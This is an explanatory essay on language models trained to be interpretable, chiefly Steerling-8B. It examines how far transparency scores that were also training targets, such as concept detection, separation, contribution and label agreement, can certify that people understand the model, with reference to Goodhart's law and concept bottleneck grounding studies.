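# When transparency metrics double as training objectives

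## Models trained to be interpretable, and the scores they report

Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of machine learning models understandable to people. Most of its methods apply to a model after training, but a smaller line of work builds interpretability into the training itself. The developer picks concepts that a person would recognise and adds terms to the training objective that reward the model for representing them. The resulting model's predictions can be broken down into named parts. As evidence that the parts match their names, developers usually report transparency metrics, which are numbers meant to indicate that people can understand how the model works. Several of these metrics are also quantities that the model was trained to improve.

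A large recent example is Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it and reports that models of this kind become more interpretable on four measures as they grow.

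### Some vocabulary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it computes a long list of numbers (4,096 in Steerling-8B) called the hidden state, which condenses what the network has extracted from the surrounding text. The last component, the output layer, turns the hidden state into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes the token more probable. Nothing in this process attaches a meaning to any individual entry in the hidden state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also say that the hidden states of the models they study at Anthropic hold rich information but are opaque to a reader as raw numbers.

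A loss function is a formula that turns the model's output into a single number for how wrong it was. Training means repeatedly running the model on text, computing the loss, and adjusting the parameters slightly to lower it. For a language model, the main loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually appeared. A developer who also wants something else can add a second formula, with a weight for how much it should count, and training will then lower the sum. A property that appears in no term of the sum may still emerge, but training doesn't push the model towards it.

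Developers also compute the loss on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. A model that had only memorised its training text would do badly on it. The validation set tests the model on new examples, but usually with the same formula that training used.

Madsen and colleagues define the remaining term, "concept", as a variable inside the model paired with a description for human readers. The variable takes part in computing the output, and a person can change it. The description consists of a short label, a one-sentence definition and a set of characteristic words. A concept can be as broad as "sports" or as narrow as the counting of ranked-choice ballots, and it can be a matter of style, such as sarcasm. Something counts as a concept if someone who knows the subject could say whether a given piece of text contains it. The definition includes both the variable and the description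 because the variable may do something other than what its label describes.

### Explaining a finished model, or building the explanation in

One way to check whether a finished model represents a concept such as ranked-choice voting is to use a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect the concept in the model's hidden state. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People or other models then name the features. In a newer approach, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two language models together, one to turn a hidden state into a written description and the other to turn the description back into a hidden state, so that the reconstruction would be as close as possible to the original.

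Madsen and colleagues argue that most such methods look for structure that may not exist, because ordinary training rewards only prediction. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses for its predictions, and a sparse autoencoder describes a network that wasn't trained to fit that description.

How far that is true is in dispute. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the individual neurons of ordinary networks, which much of the field had given up on as too tangled to study directly, and found them sparse, concisely describable and predictable. If the finding holds up, interpretable structure can appear without anyone training for it, and the case for training models to be interpretable has to rest on what that training adds.

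The two approaches also differ in what counts as evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for the accuracy of the round trip, with no explicit reward for readable or faithful descriptions. On their quantitative tests, the descriptions still became more informative as training progressed. Those tests may have weaknesses, but they were not training targets. A developer who builds concepts into a model instead writes the explanation first and trains the model to fit it.

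The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network first predicts a set of labelled concepts from the input and then predicts its answer from those concepts. A model that grades knee X-rays might first estimate whether the image shows bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then use those estimates to grade severity. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers. A concept loss compares the predicted concepts with their labels, and a prediction loss compares the final answer with the correct one. If the second step is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much each concept added to the grade. The doctor can also overrule the model by changing a concept's value by hand, which is called an intervention. For example, the doctor could set "bone spurs" to zero and see what happens to the grade.

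A short list of labelled concepts works for X-rays but cannot represent everything in a page of text. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and her colleagues extended the design to generative models. They added a second channel of unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, and another loss to keep the two channels distinct. Steerling-8B uses the same basic design but is much larger.

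### How Steerling-8B divides its hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It writes by filling in masked positions within blocks of 64 tokens, where most language models go strictly from left to right. The concept layer sits between the main network and the output layer, and it rewrites every hidden state as a sum:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The 33,732 known concepts come from a fixed library that Guide Labs prepared before training, and labels on the training text mark which of them occur in each passage. For each known concept, a small network computes an activation between 0 and 1 from the hidden state. Each concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part works the same way, with 101,196 further concepts, three for each known one. These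 have no names or labels, and training determines what they represent. The residual is the hidden state minus both parts.

The output layer is linear, so the logit of any token is a sum of the same three parts, and the two concept parts split into one term for each concept. Suppose the concept "ranked-choice voting" has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the output layer's weights for the token "ballot" is 2.5. The concept then adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the logit of "ballot", which is an exact figure rather than an estimate. From mid-training on, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time, so a complete account of one token's logit has up to 160 concept terms, plus the residual.

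This decomposition is exact by arithmetic, so it would remain exact even if every concept had the wrong name or the residual contributed nearly everything. Madsen and colleagues recognise the second danger and call such a decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

An earlier design, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only the known and unknown parts to the output layer, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two versions in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, 100 percent of each prediction passed through concepts by construction, but the model was clearly worse at language. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at around 0.31, compared with 0.36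 with the residual. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual and relied on training to keep it small.

### What training minimises

The full training objective has four terms:

total loss = language-modelling loss + detection loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The detection, reconstruction and independence losses can each have their own weight, and in pretraining, the first and longest stage, all the weights were 1. The language-modelling loss is the usual one for predicting masked tokens. The detection loss compares the concepts that the model finds in a passage with the passage's labels. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to account for everything in the hidden state that the labelled concepts do not, which leaves less in the residual. The independence loss penalises overlap between the known and unknown parts, so that the same information does not appear in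 both. The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown part. Separately from these losses, training randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10 percent in pretraining and 30 percent later, to reduce the model's reliance on it.

Early in training the model's concept predictions are unreliable, so the output layer first receives the concepts that the labels mark as present instead. This substitution, called teacher forcing, also reduces how much the language-modelling loss can push unlabelled information into the predictions. For the known concepts, Guide Labs lowered the substitution rate from 100 to 50 percent during pretraining (1.2 trillion tokens), and then to zero over a second stage called mid-training (150 billion tokens).

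### The four scores

Madsen and colleagues evaluate the result with four scores, which they call concept loss, concept independence loss, concept contribution and known concept alignment. The table uses plainer names. The base model is the model at the end of mid-training. Instruction tuning is a later stage that teaches a model to answer requests.

| Score | What it measures | Loss that trains it | Base model, 8B | After instruction tuning |
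|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (lower is better) | Whether the concept layer finds the labelled concepts in a passage | Detection loss | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Separation (lower is better) | How far the known and unknown parts overlap | Independence loss | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Contribution (higher is better, at most 1) | The share of a prediction that passes through concepts and not the residual | Reconstruction loss, indirectly | 0.876 | 0.893 |
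| Label agreement (higher is better, 1 to 5) | How well the words that a concept promotes match its name | None directly, in pretraining | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The detection and separation scores are the detection loss and the independence loss computed on validation text. The contribution score is less directly tied to a training loss, because the reconstruction loss shrinks the residual while the score measures the residual's effect on the logits. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, put the concepts' contribution at over 84 percent and argued that this matters for control, because editing a concept changes the output only if the prediction runs through the concepts. The figure counts known and unknown concepts together, so it can be high even when much of the prediction runs through concepts that have no name.

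Madsen and colleagues openly state that training targeted the first three properties they score, and they present each score only as a test of "a necessary condition for the architecture to be working as built". A model could meet all the necessary conditions and still be hard for a person to follow.

They treat label agreement differently because no term in the total loss ties a concept's vector to particular words. To measure it, they take the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most strongly and have another language model rate how well those tokens fit the concept's label and description. They call the property "not directly supervised" and include it to see whether the design produces more than it was directly trained to produce.

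This is accurate for pretraining, but mid-training complicates it. Guide Labs interleaved four short phases into mid-training to make the model respond to steering, which is intervention applied to text generation. In those phases the developers injected a concept's vector into the network and added a loss that raises the probability of the concept's characteristic words, meaning those unusually frequent in passages with that label. The judge for label agreement checks for much the same kind of words. The finished model therefore received some direct training towards label agreement, the one property that was supposed to be free of it. The effect on the score was probably small, since it was 3.73 before mid-training and 3.77 after.

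### What happens to the scores as models grow

Madsen and colleagues trained two families of models with a concept layer, diffusion models like Steerling-8B and the more common autoregressive models, which predict the next token from the ones before it. Within each of four computation budgets, they trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more text. Their main result is that all four scores improved with computation in both families. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, contrasts this result with the prevailing expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

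To describe the trend they fitted a curve to each score:

m(C) = e ± A·C⁻ᵝ

Here m is the score, C is the amount of computation, e is the value the score approaches as computation grows without limit, and β determines how fast it approaches e. The fits are moderate, with R², the proportion of the variation between models that a curve accounts for, between 0.49 and 0.75 depending on the score and the family. For several scores, the estimate of e was at the edge of the possible range, such as a perfect 5 for label agreement. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that improvement has not yet slowed enough to show where it will stop.

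Part of the scatter arises because two models can use the same amount of computation differently, one with more parameters and the other with more text, and a curve in C alone treats them as identical. In August 2026, Guide Labs presented a second set of fits that separates parameters from tokens and raises R² to between 0.62 and 0.94. In these fits, detection and separation depend mostly on model size, label agreement depends mostly on the amount of data, and contribution falls in between, so no single way of dividing computation between model size and data is best for all four scores. The company tentatively suggests that a larger hidden state has more room to keep many concepts apart, while more text makes the meaning of each concept clearer.

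The curves also produced forecasts for Steerling-8B. These were a real test because the model took 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, about 250 times the largest small-scale budget for the concept models (about 3 × 10²⁰). Extrapolation from computation alone was correct for detection (0.002) and close for contribution (0.915 predicted, 0.876 actual) and label agreement (3.87 predicted, 3.77 actual). For separation, it predicted 2.16 and the model scored 1.55, which Madsen and colleagues count as better than predicted.

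That last conclusion depends on the choice of curve. The curve with separate terms for parameters and tokens fits the small diffusion models' separation scores far better, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.75. It forecast a score of 0.62 for Steerling-8B, and the model's separation was about two and a half times worse than that. The score then rose to 2.86 with instruction tuning, above both forecasts. Whatever the trend among small models, no one can yet predict separation at 8 billion parameters.

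Steerling-8B's scores also changed unevenly during pretraining. Contribution climbed from 0.62 to 0.85. Label agreement, which more data is supposed to improve, peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then fell. Separation stayed good for most of the run but worsened sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to their training schedules, which by then masked the text heavily and supplied fewer concepts from the labels. The trend across model sizes comes from separate, mostly much smaller runs, so it does not guarantee steady improvement within a large one.

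In 2025, Ismail and colleagues trained three sizes of model in each family and measured how reliably the concept layer ranked passages containing a concept above those without it. Detection by this measure stayed flat as models grew, which makes the newer detection result look less dramatic. The design has changed since then, so the two findings do not strictly conflict, but whether detection improves with scale may depend on how it is measured.

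Guide Labs draws the broad conclusion from the scaling results that "the opacity of today's most capable systems is not a law of nature". The evidence is two training losses measured on new text, a third score that follows closely from another loss, and a fourth that a language model assigned. Larger models with more data usually do better on whatever loss their developers train them on, so one would expect at least part of the improvement even if the losses had little to do with human understanding. This leaves open what a person can conclude about a model from a better score when training has aimed at that score.

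## What a score can certify once it has been a target

A score certifies a claim if a good value gives someone a strong reason to believe the claim. Developers of interpretable models use their scores to support at least four claims, which are easy to confuse:

1. Reproduction: the concepts that the model finds in new data match the labels.
2. Dependence: the model's output depends on the labelled variable.
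3. Description: the label fully describes the information that the variable carries.
4. Legibility: a person who has the labels can correctly predict, check or correct what the model does.

The X-ray model described earlier shows how each claim can hold while the next one fails. Its variable for bone spurs might match the radiologists' labels on every new image, but the grade doesn't depend on that variable if the network computes the grade entirely through a path that bypasses the concepts. If that path is closed and the grade does depend on the variable, the variable may still carry other information, for instance by being slightly higher on images from one hospital. A doctor who sets "bone spurs" to zero then also removes the hospital information, which the label doesn't mention. Finally, if every label is complete but the grade combines 400 concepts, the doctor may still be unable to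 predict what the model will do with the next patient.

Some of these gaps have turned up in real models. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (*The Standard Interpretable Model*, 2026) trained several small language models on simple stories with 623 labelled concepts. One had a residual that training did not constrain. That model detected concepts slightly better than a model with no residual, but changing its concepts by hand had only about a third as much effect on the next token.

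Barbiero and colleagues also examined Steerling-8B and found that its output does depend on the labelled concepts. However, it took about 500 of those concepts to account for nearly all the ways the hidden state could change, which they consider too many for a person to inspect or steer directly. (This count is different from the 160 or fewer terms that make up one token's logit.)

A later claim among the four can hold even when an earlier one fails. For example, a doctor at a single hospital might correct the X-ray model well even though its "bone spurs" variable also carries information about the hospital. Problems would start when the model was used at another hospital.

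### Guide Labs' five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions. The definition is relative to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions.

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it. If the explanation implies that a token's logit will change by Δ̂ and it actually changes by Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must be no more than a set tolerance ξ.
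- Validity: training prepared the model for interventions of this kind.
- Interpretation: each concept's description is accurate about what its variable encodes.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a set fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Nativeness, agreement and coverage together specify the dependence claim. Testing that claim also requires validity, because a model's response to a kind of intervention absent from its training may reveal little about how it normally works. Late in Steerling-8B's pretraining, for example, the developers tried to steer the model by adding concept vectors to its hidden states, which training had never done. For roughly a third of the concepts, the matching activation stayed near zero no matter how strong the addition was.

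Interpretation is the description claim. Madsen and colleagues illustrate its failure with a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender, which is an instance of leakage. The explanation can give the variable's exact effect on the output even though the label is incomplete.

| Claim | Conditions that correspond to it | Scores that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | None, though it is evidence for interpretation | Detection |
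| Dependence | Nativeness, agreement, validity, coverage | Contribution, separation |
| Description | Interpretation | Label agreement, in part |
| Legibility | None | None directly |

Of the five conditions, agreement comes closest to legibility because it concerns prediction. But the prediction is calculated from the concept contributions, and no person has to make it. A model could therefore meet all five conditions even if no one could understand it. Madsen and colleagues describe interpretability as a property of the interface between a model and a human, so legibility is clearly the aim. They also limit what they promise, calling their definition "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" rather than a claim about the whole network.

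Barbiero and colleagues similarly hold that formal properties such as dependence need no user study, because mathematics or measurement can settle them. In their view, user studies can test whether a person can predict or control the model on unseen inputs.

### The sceptical argument

Someone who doubts that trained scores are good evidence could argue as follows:

1. A transparency metric is a proxy for legibility.
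2. Training raises the score by any available route.
3. Some of those routes leave legibility unchanged.
4. Therefore a rise in a score that training has targeted is only weak evidence that legibility has risen.

The first premise is hard to dispute for Steerling-8B. Its four scores come from labels, hidden states, logits and a judging model, and none measures whether a person succeeded at any task.

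The second follows from how training works. Each step changes the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, whether or not the change helps a reader. But training only finds ways to lower the loss that it can reach by small steps, so one that exists in theory may never matter in practice.

There is some evidence for the third premise. The contribution score counts unknown concepts too, so it can rise when part of the prediction moves out of the residual and into unnamed variables, which doesn't help a reader. The failed attempt at steering is further evidence, because it came from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) late in pretraining, when three of the four scores had drifted only modestly.

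A rise in a score that was a training target is weak evidence that legibility improved, and how weak depends on how likely the score was to rise even if legibility did not improve. Suppose the score would rise in 95 percent of training runs that improve legibility and in 90 percent of runs that do not. Seeing it rise then multiplies the odds that legibility improved by only 95/90, or about 1.06. A score that no one had trained on might rise in 60 percent of the runs that improve legibility and 20 percent of the others, in which case a rise would triple the odds.

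A trained score that fails to rise is more informative than one that rises, because a rise mostly shows that training did what it was set up to do. With the same invented figures, a failure to rise would halve the odds (5 percent against 10). This fits Madsen and colleagues' description of their scores as tests of necessary conditions, on which a poor result counts heavily against the model.

### Why accuracy does not raise the same worry

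The argument may seem to count against ordinary accuracy scores too. Developers train an image classifier to produce the right labels, then report how often it does so on new images, and nobody objects. The detection score comes from the same procedure, so a reader could ask why it should be treated differently.

When a model sorts X-rays by severity, the severity grade is, apart from labelling mistakes, what the user wants, so new images test whether the model can supply it. A concept label in a transparency metric is only a proxy for a person's understanding of the model. Testing on new data will show whether the model merely memorised its training labels, but not how far the labels are from that understanding, because the new data carry the same kind of label.

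The objection is partly right. As far as reproduction is concerned, detection is a kind of accuracy, and new data can certify it to the usual standard. Accuracy also loses its special status when it is used as a proxy for something else. If a developer cites a model's score on a medical exam as proof that it can treat patients, people ask whether the developer trained it for the exam.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

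The sceptic's worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them for control. The better-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) give the example of exams in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Students who know more normally get better results, but students with enough at stake may cheat, which improves their results but not their knowledge.

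*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and its proxy. Each has a counterpart in a model with a concept layer.

**Regressional.** Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for whatever errors the score contains. Suppose a developer saves many checkpoints and picks one for its score, where

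score = legibility + noise

Measure both parts as distances from the average checkpoint, and let them be independent and normally distributed. For a checkpoint with score s,

expected legibility = s × Var(legibility) / (Var(legibility) + Var(noise))

If legibility and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A checkpoint chosen for a score of +2 then has an expected legibility of +1, and the other +1 is expected to be noise. If the noise has three times the variance of legibility, the expected legibility falls to +0.5.

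The developer still chose sensibly, since the chosen checkpoint is probably more legible than average, but the score exaggerates the gain. The label-agreement judge rates a random sample of concepts. If that sample happened to favor this checkpoint, measuring again with a fresh one should lower the score to about +1. But if the checkpoint's vectors happen to promote the sort of word that the judge overrates, the score will stay near +2 however often the developer repeats the test.

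An **extremal** failure occurs when a proxy tracks its goal over the usual range but diverges from it at the extremes. Label agreement could plausibly fail this way. For a topic such as ranked-choice voting, a vector that promotes "ballot" and "runoff" has probably picked up the topic. But the library also contains stylistic concepts. Sarcastic writing seldom contains the word "sarcasm", so a vector that faithfully represented sarcasm might promote no obviously related words. Improving the vectors for topical concepts can raise the average score a long way, but a perfect 5 would require the stylistic vectors to promote related words too, which might make them represent style less well.

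A **causal** failure occurs when someone intervenes on the score, or on a link between the score and the goal, and the two stop moving together. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes the grades. In a concept layer, label agreement is informative because a vector that has captured a concept tends to promote the concept's characteristic words. The steering phases in Steerling-8B's mid-training rewarded those words directly, so part of any later agreement (probably a small part) could come from the reward rather than from a better representation of the concept.

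In the adversarial case, a second party with different aims may exploit the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this mechanism with Campbell's law, which says that the more a quantitative indicator matters to social decisions, the more people corrupt it. In tests on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues compared two ways to store the vectors of the unknown concepts. The full version had a contribution score of about 0.90 and the compressed version about 0.80, with identical label agreement. If a regulator required a score of 0.9, a company could therefore pass by using more memory, without making any named concept clearer. Guide Labs had no such incentive and chose the compressed version.

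Optimising for a proxy does not always reduce the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often it does in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent learns to cross for a reward. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward, then put agents under increasing pressure to maximise the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. In the rest, it was as high at maximum pressure as at any earlier point. Their analysis also explains why a drop is less likely when the proxy is close to the true reward.

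The percentage depends on the mix of environments tested, which are far simpler than a language model. Still, it counts against any version of the sceptical argument in which training on a proxy must backfire. The version above is more modest and requires only that the score could have risen just as well without an improvement in legibility, even if legibility did not fall.

### Three routes of pressure

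A developer can optimize for a score through the loss, the choice of settings or checkpoints, or the architecture. The loss is the easiest to notice because the developer writes it down, so an outsider who reads the formula can see that training targeted detection and separation.

Developers can use a metric to choose between models without adding it to the training loss. Label agreement had no loss of its own in pretraining, and the judge's ratings of it were never used in a training step. But Madsen and colleagues used those ratings to decide how far to lower the rate of teacher forcing, the substitution of labelled concepts for predicted ones. They tried floors of 50 percent and zero on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both versions were equally good at language, but label agreement climbed to about 3.7 with the floor at 50 percent and stalled near 2.6 with the floor at zero, so they chose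 50 percent.

The pressure on the score was mild, because the developers compared only two options for each of seven design choices, which leaves little room for luck. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two candidates averages about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages about 2.5. The developers also accepted a lower contribution score in some cases, such as when they compressed the unknown concepts and when they kept the residual. A gap of 1.1 points on a five-point scale looks too large to be chance variation in the judge's sampling, although it comes from a single comparison.

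Architecture works differently because it can fix a score in advance. The version of the model without a residual would have had a contribution score of 100 percent before training began, so we would learn nothing by measuring it. But the score would guarantee dependence more strongly than any measurement could, because the guarantee holds for every possible input, not only those tested.

Barbiero and colleagues compared constraints in the loss with constraints in the architecture, using toy networks. In one experiment, networks learned from four examples to predict a concept value and an output for points on a plane. The constraint was that the output should change only where the concept changes. A plain network violated it almost everywhere. Another network had an extra loss that penalised violations at one chosen point. After about 1,000 rounds of training, it did as well at that point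 as a network built to compute its output from the concept alone. Further away it violated the constraint, while the purpose-built network satisfied it everywhere.

The contrast is partly an artefact of the set-up, since a loss applied at one point is unlikely to work across the whole plane. A loss averaged over a large dataset would affect many more inputs. But it would still give no guarantee for inputs unlike the training data, which are often the ones where people most want an explanation.

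In another experiment, Barbiero and colleagues tested whether networks preserve meaning, which they identify with order. If a person ranks one apple as rounder than another, the model's value for "round" should be higher for the first apple. They used random numbers in place of a person's scores. A network trained only to match these numbers had the smallest average error but made the most mistakes in the order the numbers were meant to represent. Adding a loss for ranking reduced the mistakes, and an architecture that used the known rankings directly reduced them further.

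Even the architectural solution's mathematical guarantee covers only pairs of examples that a person has already scored. Barbiero and colleagues reviewed dozens of existing methods, including Steerling-8B, and found none that builds a person's meaning into the architecture. The methods assume that the model's meanings match the person's, train for a match, or repair the mismatch afterwards. An architecture can guarantee that an output depends on a variable called "sports", but evidence that the variable means sports has to come from data, and training and selection can both affect a score based on that data.

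## Concept detection: what a good score shows

If a variable in a model means "sports", it should be active on text about sports and inactive on other text. The detection score is meant to measure this for all 33,732 known concepts in Steerling-8B at once, so it bears on the reproduction claim. But the score is harder to interpret than it looks, and a model can match the labels without relying on what a person would recognise as the concept.

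### How the detection loss works

Guide Labs divided its training text into chunks of about 150 tokens (256 in mathematics and code), each made up of whole sentences. A labelling model then listed the concepts in each chunk. The labels record that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk, but not at which token.

The concept layer computes a separate activation at every token, so Madsen and colleagues first combine the activations into one probability for the whole chunk:

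P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

Each k is the concept's activation at one token, read as the probability that the concept is present there. If the tokens are independent, the product is the probability that the concept is absent from all of them, and P is the probability that it appears at least once. The product runs only over masked tokens, which are hidden from the network, so the network has to infer the concept from the surrounding text.

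The cross-entropy loss is then −ln P if the label marks the concept as present and −ln(1 − P) if it does not. The detection loss is the average of this loss over all known concepts and all chunks.

Suppose that a chunk has the label "ranked-choice voting" and that its three masked tokens are "the", "ballots" and "transfer".

| Activation on "the", "ballots", "transfer" | P | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.352 | 1.04 |
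| 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.928 | 0.07 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.07 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.13 |

One high activation is enough to make the loss small, whether it is on "ballots" or "the". Training also does little to correct a misplaced activation. With the activations in the top row, a small increase in the activation on "the" lowers the loss by about twice that increase. If some other token is already at 0.9, the same increase lowers the loss by only about a twentieth as much.

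This is a sensible way to use labels that apply to whole chunks, but it can make explanations inaccurate. The terms that make up a token's logit depend on the activations at that token, so a concept that is active at the wrong token will appear in the explanation of the wrong word. Madsen and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up each concept's contributions over a chunk before reporting them. They also have about 400 million tokens of text with concept tags on individual tokens, but they used this text only in the steering phases, when the detection loss was switched off.

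When a concept is absent, faint activations still add up. An activation of 0.01 at each of 75 masked tokens gives P = 0.53, which counts as a probable detection in the loss. Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk, so the easiest way to reduce the average is to keep almost every activation extremely close to zero.

### Why the number needs a baseline

A perfect score is zero, so Steerling-8B's 0.002 looks excellent. But consider a detector that ignores the text and gives every concept the same probability, the average rate at which concepts occur. If a chunk has 10 labels, that rate is p = 10/33,732, or about 0.0003, and the expected loss is

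−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.0024 + 0.0003 = 0.0027

Ten labels per chunk is an illustration, as Madsen and colleagues do not state the average. When they tested the labelling model, they rated 4.93 million of its labels on about 597,000 chunks, which suggests an average of roughly 8 per chunk and a baseline of 0.0023. Those chunks came from a sample that the developers had enriched with rare concepts, so the validation text may have a different average. The baseline would be 0.0015 with 5 labels per chunk and 0.0039 with 15.

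A detector could improve on this baseline without using the text, by predicting each concept's average rate. If half of the 10 labels in a typical chunk came from 100 common concepts and the other half from all the rest, the baseline would fall from 0.0027 to 0.0020, which is the score Steerling-8B received.

A detector that reads the text could do far better. If it gave each of the 10 concepts present a probability of only 50 percent, and its probabilities for all the absent concepts added up to 5, it would score about 0.00035.

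This does not show that Steerling-8B ignores the text. The reported loss of 0.002 is rounded, so the actual value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025. If a model that ignored the text had a loss of 0.0027, a loss of 0.0015 would be about 44 percent lower. If that baseline were 0.0023, a loss of 0.0025 would be slightly worse than ignoring the text. Madsen and colleagues give no baseline, so readers cannot tell where Steerling-8B falls between these cases.

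A good label-agreement score does not prove that concept detection is good. Teacher forcing (the use of labelled concepts in place of detected ones) could lead a concept's vector to promote the right words even if detection was poor. The ranking test that Ismail and colleagues used in 2025 is easier to interpret, because a detector that ignored the text would rank the right passage higher half the time.

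The same problem applies to changes in the score. During pretraining, detection improved early and then slowly got worse. Madsen and colleagues describe the deterioration as small in absolute terms, but the entire difference in score between a perfect detector and one that ignores the text may be only 0.002 or 0.003. They count their forecast for Steerling-8B as a success. It was within 0.0004 of the result, but 0.0004 is also the difference between the illustrative baselines for 8 and 10 labels.

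Detection does improve with scale among the small diffusion models, but the improvement depends on how training ends. In a final phase, called annealing, the learning rate falls to zero and teacher forcing ends. The amount of computation explained about 1 percent of the variation in detection between models before that phase and 65 percent after it. It is also unclear how much further the score can fall. The curve based on computation alone approaches zero, while the curve with separate terms for parameters and tokens levels off at 0.002, which Steerling-8B has already reached.

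### Accuracy when most concepts are absent

Vision researchers have run into the same difficulty with accuracy, the share of concepts that a model correctly marks as present or absent. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, point out that a model can reach a deceptively high accuracy by marking most concepts as absent. They propose looking at precision instead:

precision = active concepts that are really present / all active concepts

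Steerling-8B's concept library is so large that accuracy barely falls even when a detector gets every pick wrong. For example, a chunk might have 10 labels and a detector might pick 32 concepts, the most that the finished model uses at one position. If the picks include all 10 labeled concepts, accuracy is 99.93 percent and precision is 31 percent. If every pick is wrong, accuracy is still 99.88 percent, but precision is zero.

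Panousis and Marcos combine precision, the accuracy of the final answer, and sparsity (the share of concepts that are inactive) into a single measure they call Clarity. They chose precision because it does not penalise a model for leaving concepts out, and a short description can be useful without being complete. However, a detector that finds one obvious concept and misses nine others can have perfect precision.

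They applied the measure to concept bottleneck models for images, including several that learn to select a few concepts for each image. These models learned the selection from the final answer alone, with a penalty for using too many concepts. High accuracy on the answer often meant lower precision, because the models selected concepts that helped tell the classes apart but were not in the image. In a study with people, Clarity followed users' trust more closely than the standard metrics did, although users can trust a model they do not understand.

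This result is a point in favor of a detection loss. When nothing in training ties a model's choice of concepts to labels, the model can use the named concepts as codes for the answer. A detection loss penalizes this, at least where the codes disagree with the labels.

### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Precision only compares a model's concepts with the labels. A model may correctly predict a curved beak without using the beak in the image, for example by recognising the species and inferring the beak's shape from that. Images make this possible to check, since a person can point to the beak.

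Much of the evidence comes from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that researchers commonly use to test concept bottleneck models. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) dates the discovery of the problem to 2021, when Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues published heat maps of the image regions that influenced a model's concepts. For concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour, the maps covered the whole bird. These were individual examples, but in 2024 Qihan Huang and colleagues turned the observation into a test by checking whether the peak of each concept's map fell near the right body part. For most concepts in standard models it did not, across eight image networks.

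*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of check in a wider set of tests. For models trained with concept labels, the tests cover grounding (whether a concept relies on the right part of the image), leakage, how distinct the concepts are, how many of them the final answer needs, and whether a concept picks out similar-looking regions in different images. The researchers trained six kinds of concept bottleneck model three times each, using the same type of image network and three datasets that come with outlines of the relevant parts.

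Their main measure of grounding starts from a heat map for one concept in one image:

grounding = positive influence inside the correct part / positive influence in the whole image

A score of 1 means that all the evidence for "curved beak" came from the beak. The table gives the range of scores across the six models for three ways of making the heat map.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Grounding, Grad-CAM | Grounding, Guided Grad-CAM | Grounding, Input×Gradient |
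|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (112 concepts, 200 species) | 95–96%, one model 72% | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet (40 concepts, 158 classes) | 98–99% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part (4 concepts per class) | 96–97%, one model 77% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

Alshami and colleagues conclude that models can have high concept accuracy but weak grounding. The regions for a given concept were somewhat similar across images, averaging 46 to 52 percent similarity on CUB and 34 to 40 percent on Pascal-Part. The researchers suggest that the models often focus on the same thing each time, but that it is the whole object or a large area around the part.

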